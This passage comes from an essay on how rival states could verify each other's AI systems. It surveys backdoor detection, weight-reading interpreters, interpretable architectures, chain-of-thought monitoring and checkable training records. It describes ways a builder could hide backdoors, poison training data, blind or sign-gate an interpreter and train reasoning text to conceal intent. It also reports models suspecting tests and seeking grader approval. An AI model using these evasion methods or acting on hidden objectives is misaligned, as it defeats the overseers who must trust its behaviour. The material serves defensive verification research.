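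Some lattice problems could also be broken while others remain hard. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind used in several encryption standards. The white-box theorem relies on unstructured lattices. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better attack on those, with or without a quantum computer, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for their security. Another threat to lattices had receded in August, when Bernstein (2026) reported a computer-checked proof that a supposedly fast quantum algorithm for a related problem takes exponential time.

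Some discoveries may be unpublished. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the US National Security Agency called for an immediate move to newer encryption after AI companies contacted it privately. The agency said the companies' discoveries affect some systems in use. Tangermann (2026) notes in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that no company has publicly announced a way to break RSA and similar standards.

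If A secretly knew how to break the signature scheme B had used, A could forge the trigger, and B might never find out. But B can choose any scheme, so it only has to find one that A can't break. As AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out, breaking one algorithm is much easier than proving that every relevant algorithm is breakable.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

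People wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply the same idea to backdoors. Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, so that results wrap around like hours on a clock. It gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y reliably, A can do the following:

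1. Pick a random number u.
2. Ask the program for x + u and for y − u.
3. Ask it to add the two answers. The u cancels out, which leaves x + y.
4. Repeat with new random numbers and take the most common result.

One round is correct if all three answers are, which happens about 61% of the time (0.85³). After 101 rounds, the most common result is right about 99% of the time. A never learns which inputs the program gets wrong. A wrong answer stored for this particular x and y does no harm, because A almost certainly never submits that pair.

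Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for some machine learning tasks. Their methods can correct a model's answer to a single question if the true answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula. They can produce an entire clean model if the true answers are close to a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Because the methods rely on these assumptions about the task rather than on the builder's honesty, and need only black-box access, they work even against backdoors that nobody can detect.

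A would have trouble using this method because nobody knows how to replace "should this system attack the grid?" with random questions whose answers combine into the right one. A would also have to ensure that every request to B's system went through the procedure for as long as the agreement lasted. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

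An alternative from the 2022 paper is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This neutralises a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change that activates it. But a builder who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, and the noise needed to neutralise that may make the model useless.

### Kinds of model that an inspector can defend

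Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and the distribution of inputs it will face.
2. Chance picks one of these inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the honest model on at most a small share ε of inputs.
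4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can train a new model on examples of the suspect model's answers. The backdoor will rarely affect any of these examples, so the new model will probably answer the suspicious input as the suspect model would without the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times and checks whether the suspect model's answer matches the majority answer.

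The chance of error is roughly proportional to dε, where ε is the chance that a random input contains the trigger and d measures how flexible the class of models is. d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Even if d is in the trillions, a trigger that is one of 10^40 strings is rare enough for this defence to work. Rarity alone therefore doesn't protect a backdoor from a defender with unlimited computing power.

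Real defenders have limited time, but a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn any model in the class from examples. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow an even faster defence when all inputs are equally likely. About one input in a billion (2^30) reaches any given endpoint 30 questions deep, so in a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about one in a million goes that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs almost always has to sit at the end of a long path, so the defender can flag every input that goes unusually deep and rarely raise a false alarm.

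Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defence exists for general circuits of reasonable size if one-way functions exist and a strong form of obfuscation is possible. Obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no fast defence works for all neural networks either. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a fast defence exists for shallow circuits, which compute in relatively few consecutive steps.

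Even the positive results don't fully apply to A, because they cover only attackers whose method works for a randomly chosen trigger. B can choose its own trigger, and Christiano and colleagues note that allowing that choice would make undetectable backdoors too easy to insert.

### Inspecting the training as well

An inspector who sees only a finished model has to consider every way B could have produced it. Being able to check the training leaves far fewer possibilities. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a builder ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. These proofs wouldn't stop the white-box backdoor by themselves, because its builder follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

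A could supply the random numbers itself, or the two states could generate them together. Each would commit to a secret number before seeing the other's, and they would then add the two numbers. The sum is random as long as at least one state chose its number at random. The proofs would take B much more computation than the training. They also work best when both sides have agreed on a standard training procedure, but B would normally design its own.

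Training data is a less promising place for B to hide a backdoor than the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a backdoor only by labelling examples according to a secret rule about which inputs are triggers. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from the examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it in the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, training can't install the backdoor.

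Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When Kaneko chose the secret so that learning the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

So if A could rule out tampering with the random numbers, direct editing of the weights, and training inputs designed around a secret, B's backdoor would lose its cryptographic protection, but A still might not find it. Kaneko assumes that the defender has examples of triggers, and an inspector with all the weights may have none. A would have to look for suspicious examples in the training data, as Lamerton and Roger did. Even if B trained the system honestly in A's presence, the system could end up with an objective that neither state wanted.

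### What a state could do with this

B doesn't need a state's resources to benefit from these theorems, and any large government could employ people able to implement a signature scheme. If A's best option is to guess B's key, A's resources help it little, because each extra bit in the key doubles A's work and adds almost none to B's. B could offset a billion-fold increase in A's computing power by adding about 30 bits.

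If one-way functions exist, no feasible amount of black-box testing can let A rule out a deliberate backdoor, which is reason enough for A to insist on more than black-box access. No theorem settles whether B can hide a backdoor in a large language model from an inspector who has all the weights. A shouldn't assume that B's cryptographers know only what has been published.

These theorems cover only what B plants on purpose. If B's system picked up a hostile objective by accident, nobody chose a key to protect it, and A's audits have a better chance of finding it. A deliberate backdoor also needs people to design it, guard the key and decide when to use it, and A's spies could learn about it from them.

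## Using AI systems to interpret a rival's network

If B hands over a large model, A has billions of weights to examine, plus new activations for every input it tries. An AI interpreter, an AI system that examines another network and reports what that network does or aims at, could do much of this work. The interpreter could be an agent that questions the network and runs experiments on it, like the investigator in AuditBench. It could also be a model that translates activations into ordinary language, or a language model that reads the weights as rows of numbers.

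Reading weights is especially attractive for A because it requires no inputs. A loyalty that affects behavior only in a border crisis is stored in the weights all the time, so an interpreter that understood the weights could find it without simulating a crisis.

### Translating activations into language

A natural language autoencoder describes a network's activations in a few sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the network they want to understand:

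1. They run the original network on some text and record its activations h at one layer.
2. One copy, the verbaliser, receives h and writes a description.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a list of numbers ĥ that should match h.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared difference between h and ĥ.

If the descriptions contained no information about h, the reconstructor's best possible output would be the average of all activations. The trained systems recovered 60–80% of the variation around that average.

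A description can produce a good reconstruction and still be false, because the training doesn't reward truth. It doesn't reward readable language either, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The descriptions stay readable in practice, partly because both copies first learn from ordinary summaries, but they contain false details. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt.

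The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them with other methods. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in other languages.

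Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on the model from the original auditing game. An AI auditor using these descriptions found the hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded in under 3%. Working without the training data is useful for A, since B might withhold or doctor it, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

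The descriptions could also help A interpret its own tests. They indicated that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. If A knew which of its tests B's system had recognised, it could exclude them when calculating a bound on the failure rate. Nobody can check the descriptions against what a model really believes, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they indicated suspicion less often when the test was more realistic, as accurate descriptions should.

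Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, also make mistakes. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle's stated confidence barely predicts whether its answer is right. More training does not necessarily fix such errors. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as natural language autoencoders train, their descriptions become more useful for predicting behaviour but include more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that long training can make these autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks. Both papers present modifications that reduce the problem.

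### Reading raw weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of four small game-playing networks as text. Astra had no tools and couldn't run the networks, but it named the game each one played. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment within days. Their paper, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), reports that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the answers depended on how the weights were arranged.

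Most of the information came from the first layer. Each network's input is a 10 × 10 board, and every first-layer weight belongs to one square and one kind of object. If a kind of object never appears on a square during training, its weights for that square stay small. The sizes of the weights therefore show where each kind of object appeared in the game, and a person can see this too by plotting them.

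The researchers then trained networks on games outside the original experiment. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time. But it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and it missed the action that whacks them. For A, this would be like learning that B's system deals with power grids without learning what it does to them.

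Goworek and colleagues also tried an audit. They trained pairs of small language models with 190 million weights each and poisoned one model in each pair so that it wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They told Astra that one model was poisoned and asked which one. In other tests, Astra compared adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. The last column gives the probability of doing at least as well by guessing.

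| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| A model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| An adapter that made a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| An adapter with a backdoor, at two levels of effort | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 | 89% and 43% |

Astra never found a trigger or described the malicious behaviour. When the model had been poisoned throughout training, Astra noticed that some rare symbols had been used during training and took them for the trigger. These symbols probably came from the gibberish. When the model had been poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that it had learned to stop writing early.

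These tests were also easier than A's task because Astra always had two candidates and knew that one was bad, whereas A would have one system and no clean version to compare it with. The score of 10 out of 10 is less impressive because the researchers had trained those two models separately and their weights differed in many ways. The 32 comparisons of malicious and harmless adapters involved only four adapters, so they are weaker evidence than 32 independent cases.

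### Familiar answers and unfamiliar networks

Results on other networks are mixed. Astra failed in all four attempts to tell, from weights alone, which of two small language models had learned to flatter its user. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, later gave Claude Opus 5.5 a similar task on newly trained models, and it succeeded in all six attempts. Opus 5.5 also named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts, although the input was the console's memory, which has no board to map. But when Kundu asked what language a text model had learned from, Opus 5.5 answered "English" all 15 times, including for models trained on Python code and on Japanese in Roman letters.

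Other studies also show this habit of giving the most familiar answer. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* tested Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Opus 5.5 described a network trained on satellite photographs as one that recognised animals. Another network sorted pictures into ten categories from a famous dataset, with the vehicles and animals in a standard order. After the researcher changed the order, Opus 5.5 still found the two groups because it had calculated them from the weights. However, it had filled in the category names from memory, so every pair it interpreted was wrong.

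*Mixed Signals* (Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza, 2026) asked three language models what small brain-signal networks had been trained to do. The best score was 33%, compared with 29% on control networks that had learned no task. The result was much better when Opus 5.5 could run code and try the network on recordings. Three heart-signal networks relied on an irrelevant recording artefact, such as mains hum, and Opus 5.5 identified it in all three. It didn't report an artefact in a fourth case that had none.

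*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) separated the effect of seeing the weights from the effect of being able to calculate. Liu and Yang trained networks to predict patients' deaths and planted an unusual relationship in some of them. Without tools, Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. With a calculation tool, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted. It did just as well when the tool showed only the network's predictions and not its weights.

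A still needs the weights despite this. Liu and Yang's networks had at most 20 inputs and responded fairly smoothly to them, so a moderate number of well-chosen queries could reveal most of what they did. But if B's system responds to one secret string out of 10^40, queries won't find it.

A frontier model is also far bigger than any of these networks. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, roughly 5,000 times as many as the Turing Institute's language models. Kundu's most compact format took about 2.6 word fragments of text per weight, so printing Kimi K2's weights that way would take about 2.6 trillion fragments. At the $4 per million that Kundu paid, one reading would cost about $10 million, which a state could afford. But no current model can take in that much text at once, so A would have to divide the weights among many readers. They might then miss behaviour in B's system that depends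 on how the parts work together.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested agents on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion weights. In one group of tasks, the agents had to decide whether a network lacked a skill or had the skill but was blocked from using it. Three Claude models scored about 0.5 out of 1, roughly what guessing would score. A would need to make this distinction to know whether B's system is unable to attack A's grid or is able to but doesn't.

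### Accusing a harmless system

Most of these experiments reward an interpreter for finding something. A also needs an interpreter that can report that nothing is wrong, because a false accusation could wreck an agreement.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested this on networks that screen requests for radiotherapy against four written rules. Reading only the weights, Opus 5.5 identified the planted fault in 16 of 18 faulty networks, although it found only one of three hidden triggers. Of the five healthy networks, it cleared only two without pressure, and a third when the researchers demanded an answer after time had run out. It wrongly reported a fault in the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Nusrat and Nusrat consider the results on healthy networks more important than the detection rate, because an auditor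 can't clear a model for use unless it can reliably say that nothing is wrong.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model specifically to read weights. They taught it to recognise harmless defects in tiny networks of about 2,000 weights, then tested it on backdoors it had not been trained on. For one kind of backdoor, it caught 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged 20% of the clean ones.

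Suppose A could get this accuracy on a full-sized model and thought there was a 10% chance that B's system had such a backdoor. Of 1,000 systems like B's, 100 would have the backdoor, and the oracle would flag 94 of them. It would also flag 180 of the 900 clean systems. Only 94 of the 274 flagged systems, or about a third, would have the backdoor. A clean report would be more informative, because only 6 of the 726 systems that passed would have it. But these figures apply only to the kind of backdoor in the test.

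### Whose interpreter?

Even an accurate interpreter is useful only if both A and B trust it. If A supplies it, B has to let a rival's AI system examine one of its most sensitive networks. Along with the objective of B's network, the interpreter might report to A the network's abilities or the weaknesses in foreign networks that it can exploit. A could also have trained the interpreter to report hostile intent whenever A wanted a pretext to leave the agreement.

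If B supplies the interpreter, A has to worry that it might conceal something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) showed that an interpreter can miss one particular thing and otherwise work well. They trained models to keep a secret word, such as "leaf", while giving clues about it. In the clearest case, an activation oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. An oracle trained on a model hiding that word named it only 35% of the time, while oracles trained on models hiding a different word named it 71% of the time. Other methods could still detect the word inside the oracle that often failed to name it.

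Nobody had trained that oracle to hide the secret, but B could presumably create a blind spot on purpose. In natural language autoencoders, the verbaliser starts as a copy of the network being inspected, so if B's system has a secret loyalty, its interpreter may start with the same one.

A and B could each supply an interpreter and compare the reports. If each interpreter missed 20% of hidden objectives and their errors were independent, both would miss only 4% of them. But language models learn from much of the same text and tend to fall back on the same familiar answers, so their errors wouldn't be independent. Nusrat and Nusrat recorded four false claims from two different Claude models, and the same rule was blamed in all four.

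A and B would also need a way to settle disagreements. If an interpreter flags B's system and supplies an input that makes it misbehave, both states can run that input and check the result. B could insist on this kind of proof, which would protect it from most false accusations. However, Astra identified the poisoned model ten times but never found the trigger, so this rule would have dismissed ten correct accusations. A clean report can't be proved in a similar way, so if both interpreters find nothing, A has to rely on their past performance.

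**Planted test cases.** To establish such a record, A and B could each prepare some networks with known hidden behaviour and some without, and have the interpreter examine them all. This would measure how often it misses hidden behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm, but only for the kinds of behaviour they planted. Kabra and colleagues measured detectors by the probability that a backdoored network looks more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. A simple statistical detector scored 0.93 on one kind of backdoor and 0.45 on a fainter version. The weight oracle scored between 0.74 and 0.89 on all four kinds of backdoor they tried.

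A test with other words wouldn't have exposed the blind spot for "leaf". A could improve the test by planting the objective it most fears, such as attacking A's grid, but it would have to guess fairly precisely what B wanted to hide.

B could also build an interpreter that passes every test but gives a false report on B's own system. B chooses the network that the interpreter inspects, so it could hide a digital signature in the last digits of that network's weights and have the interpreter report "clean" whenever it finds a valid signature. No feasible number of planted cases would reveal this, just as no feasible number of queries reveals a signature backdoor in any other classifier. A could try to destroy the signature by rounding the weights or adding a little noise before the interpreter gets them. A could also search the interpreter's own weights for a mechanism that checks signatures,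 but that would again require interpreting an opaque network.

A and B would also have to agree on the instructions, because whoever writes them can influence the verdict without changing the interpreter. With a one-sentence instruction and no tools, Astra declined 17 of Liu and Yang's 21 audit and repair tasks. With a paragraph telling it to make reasonable assumptions and continue, it declined none of 24. When the researchers also specified what to compare the network with, Astra raised false alarms on an unbiased network in all three attempts.

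Leskelä suggests that rivals could jointly build an arbitrator, a much more capable AI system whose only purpose would be to verify their commitments. Because several parties would take part, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. The arbitrator would have to keep growing to stay well ahead of the systems it evaluated, and the gains from cooperation would have to outweigh the resources it used. Leskelä thinks this might be feasible if rivals make most of their valuable commitments early and need the arbitrator only for a limited time.

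But a jointly built network would still be opaque. Either state could poison its training data, as the Turing Institute's researchers poisoned theirs, so A and B would have to inspect the finished arbitrator for backdoors. Even if both states were honest, training could give the arbitrator an objective that neither wanted. Such a flaw could be worse than one in B's system, because the arbitrator would have access to both states' networks and be more capable than either.

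Leskelä also describes chains of trust. If A and B don't trust each other but both trust a third state, C, then C could inspect B's system on A's behalf. A would no longer need to trust B's interpreter but would need to trust C's, and C might be no better than A at checking that interpreter.

### Whether a more capable reader would succeed

An arbitrator would help only if a more capable system could understand a less capable one. Leskelä doubts this, as her example of the salamander's brain shows. She expects an arbitrator to rely partly on a system's history, small inconsistencies in its behaviour and other outward signs. But one commenter on her proposal thinks a very large network might well be able to verify another's commitments. The commenter suggests that scrutinising a network may be easier than hiding intentions in it, perhaps even without much information about its training.

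The experiments give Leskelä's doubts some support. Astra, a frontier model, mostly missed how the games worked, even though the game networks had only about 17,000 weights. But Astra wasn't allowed to use tools, which was a severe handicap, as Liu and Yang's results show. AI systems are also quickly getting better at interpreting networks. In Goworek and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly guessed, answering "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 networks right. Interpreters a year from now may do much better than those of November 2026.

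There is very little evidence on whether scrutinizing a network is easier than concealing something in it, because hardly any of these experiments involved someone trying to fool the interpreter. Kabra and colleagues came closest by testing backdoors trained to look normal to simple statistical detectors. The weight oracle scored 0.82 on these, about as well as on other backdoors, but they weren't trained to fool the oracle. If B had a copy of A's interpreter, B could train its system until the interpreter reported nothing suspicious.

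If A could keep the weights, it would have an advantage of its own, because B would have to fool every interpreter A built later. The commenter's optimism is most plausible for objectives that B's system picked up by accident. If B planted a backdoor deliberately, sound cryptography could probably hide its trigger from even a much better interpreter.

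## Building AI systems so that a rival can inspect them

An inspector who has to accept whatever network the builder trained is at a large disadvantage. A and B could reduce this disadvantage by agreeing in advance on a standard for how each will build its system. If B's system didn't meet the standard, A could reject it without having to prove it was dangerous, and B would have to build one that did. The standard could cover the structure of the network, the language in which the system reasons, and the records B keeps of its training.

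### Networks with few connections

An ordinary network is hard to read partly because each neuron connects to so many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero, up to about 999 in every 1,000. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, they then deleted as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance on that task. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than the part that remained in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

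One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model needed only nine connections for this. One neuron detects the opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later layer carries that information to the end of the text. The researchers could also use the circuits to predict mistakes. One circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the whole text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors, and their test confirmed this.

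If B's whole system were this readable, a mechanism for checking secret signatures would probably be easy to spot. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. If that ratio held for larger models, a system that would normally cost $100 million to train would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which sparsity wouldn't fix.

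Milder designs reduce a model's performance less, but they also reveal less about how it works. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) limited how far the parts of a 29-million-weight model could mix their signals. Fully separating the parts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by 8%, while partly separating them raised it by 2.5%.

Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, is much larger, with about eight billion weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, added a layer of named concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000, just before the step that selects each word. Anyone can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to the selection. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models whose developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.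 In experiments at different scales, the concept layer imposed a small penalty that didn't grow with the model.

This is encouraging, but the concept layer comes after an ordinary opaque network, which determines which concepts are active. A might see that the concepts "power grid" and "attack" contributed to an output without being able to find the trigger that activated them. Part of the output also comes from a remainder with no named concepts, and B could try to route a secret through it.

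Researchers disagree about whether making a model readable has to reduce its performance. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, finds that models with a readable design typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks. Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, call the trade-off "an artefact of model design" and report readable language models that perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. A related argument is that many different models can do a given task well, so some of them are probably easy to understand. Leskelä doubts that this extends to general intelligence, especially when rivals are competing and efficiency matters. The question is still open for frontier systems because nobody has built a readable one.

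### Networks compiled from programs

B could also start from a readable program and turn it into a network. GPT-6 Astra did this for the video game Breakout. It worked out a strategy from the game's code, then wrote the network's weights directly, without training, to carry out that strategy. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero.

Goworek and colleagues gave these weights to Claude Opus 5.5 and to another copy of Astra, and asked each to translate them back into Python code without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The translations also showed that the network predicts where the ball will land and ignores the bricks. For A, a translation like this would be almost as good as the readable programs in the theory of program equilibrium.

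Hand-written networks work best on tasks that hardly need a network. Models scored higher on those tasks when they wrote their strategies as ordinary programs, so B could hand over the program instead. No simple program recognises handwritten digits, and Astra's hand-written networks identified them correctly only about 50% of the time. A trained network of the same design was right 97% of the time, and even comparing each image with the average image of each digit was right 82% of the time.

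Planning is another weak point. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had language models write networks for ten games. The networks played perfectly where a single check of the position was enough to find the best move. In two chess endgames, they succeeded 84.9% and 100% of the time at a tactic one move deep, but only 0.57% and 9.13% of the time in full play. Defending a country's computer networks requires both fuzzy recognition and long-range planning, so B couldn't compile a competitive system this way.

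B could compile only a small part, such as a gate that blocks any command addressed to A's grid. A could verify the gate, but Leskelä's objection to modular designs would still apply: a capable system could use trustworthy parts for underhanded purposes.

### Reasoning in ordinary language

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, in text known as the chain of thought. A standard network does a fixed amount of calculation for each word fragment, so long reasoning has had to pass through this text, where a person or another AI system can read it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists rules that the United States and China might agree on. The first is that both would keep their systems' reasoning readable and not build frontier systems that reason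 in "neuralese", internal numbers that never become text.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work:

1. The model needs the text for complex reasoning.
2. The text is in readable language.
3. It matches what the model actually computed.
4. A monitor reading it catches harmful behaviour.
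5. The monitor does better with the text than it would by watching the model's actions alone.

The evidence was fairly good until recently. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that reading their reasoning was much more effective than watching only their actions and answers. In September 2026, however, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, which weakens the first condition. Google DeepMind says its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, although its text is still legible.

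The third condition matters most for verifying an objective, and the evidence for it is weak. Claude Mythos Preview's unwritten suspicions of being tested are one example of what the text can omit. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a model's text can be useful without explaining its behaviour. They gave models factual questions with a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor could tell when the hint had changed an answer, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. By contrast, when the models reasoned about security flaws in code, the researchers found relevant information inside the network that influenced its output, but a monitor did no better than always giving the most common verdict, even when given the correct answer.

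B could also tamper with the text. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide bad intentions while still acting on them. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore advises developers to avoid training the text to "look nice". B might train the text this way on purpose, though an honest company might also do it by accident. A couldn't tell from innocent-looking text whether B had trained the system to produce it, so this term would need a second one that let A check the training.

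A would also need the raw text of the system's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows outsiders only summaries of its models' reasoning. Somebody would have to keep reading the raw text for as long as B used the system, because a backdoor that waits for a signed message leaves no trace in the text until the message arrives.

**Wording the rule.** *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online debate, compares two rules. The first lets a company use a model only if the model can't carry out difficult sabotage without a monitor catching it, so developers can choose any design they can monitor. The second bans designs that reason in neuralese. Its defender argues that by the time anyone can test a finished model, its builder has spent a fortune on it and will dispute every bad result. That argument is even stronger between states. A rule about design also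 gives A something to check before B has trained anything. But Astra's results suggest that text can become less informative even when a model still writes it, so A and B would be better off with both rules.

### A training history that can be checked

A checkable history would tie the finished weights to the data B declared, so that B couldn't easily hold back incriminating data from A's auditors. The basic procedure, called proof of learning, has B log its training so that A can repeat parts of it. With the protections that later work has added, it would go roughly as follows:

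1. Before training, B publishes hashes of its data, its network design, its starting weights and the seed for its random numbers. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but B can't feasibly find a different file with the same fingerprint.
2. During training, B saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive moments, and publishes a hash of each. Every entry in the record also includes a hash of the entry before it, so B can't rewrite the record later.
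3. Once B can no longer change the record, A picks some stretches of the training at random.
4. For each stretch, B produces the opening checkpoint and the data that came next. On a computer that both states trust, inspectors confirm that these match the published hashes, repeat the training steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
5. A confirms that the record starts from the agreed weights and that its last checkpoint is the declared model.

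A can check the run by repeating only some of its steps. By the same arithmetic as for repeated tests, if A checks 1% of steps, it has a 95% chance of catching B when 300 steps are false, but only about a 10% chance when ten are. B would therefore want to forge as few steps as possible. At the extreme, it could swap the honest weights for different ones in a single step. A could make such a swap much riskier for B by also repeating every step in which the weights moved unusually far.

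Liu and Sharma built a working system of this kind (*Training Witnesses*, 2026). It takes a fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays about 1% of the steps. On a model with two billion weights, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It detected nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap enough data to poison a model, but the false data in these tests was spread evenly over the training, which is the easiest case for random checks. For speed, the system also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or alter this program, but an inspector shouldn't assume that when the trainer is a state.

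**Where the check can fail.** The first difficulty is rounding. Different chips can round the same calculation differently, and *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these discrepancies can accumulate over a training run until the final weights differ. So an honest rerun may not match exactly, and if A accepts near matches, B gains some room for forgery.

The alternative is to make training exactly repeatable. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate that this would add 1.6–8.2% to the cost of training a large model, and that their whole verification scheme would add about 2–10%. They are projecting costs for a system that doesn't exist yet, and in June 2026 they thought a usable prototype was about three years away.

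B could also invent the record. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers have constructed false logs that pass the basic test and take less computation to produce than honest training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes two defences against such logs. The trainer commits to its random seed beforehand, and the inspector tests whether each checkpoint fits the most recent declared data unusually well, as real checkpoints do for a short time. These defences caught every attack known at the time, but Liu and Sharma point out that the second test can't rule out undeclared data, because a model can fit the declared data well and still have learned from something else.

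Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have A's inspectors install a device that B doesn't control, which would record hashes of the messages between B's computers during training. Any false record B provided would then have to match those hashes too. However, Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to detect code and data designed to fool partial repetition.

The largest gap is in the later stages of training. The Peigné-Lefebvre scheme covers the initial training of dense models, in which every weight takes part in every calculation. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, or designs that use only some of their weights at a time, such as Kimi K2. During reinforcement learning, though, versions of o3 became more inclined to seek the grader's approval. So even if A had an excellent record of how B's system learned to predict text, it could have a poor record of how the system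 acquired its aims.

Even with a complete record, A still couldn't tell what those aims were. But A's auditors would have the right data to search and could rule out that B had edited the weights by hand, which would make a deliberate backdoor harder to hide.

### Whether B would keep its side

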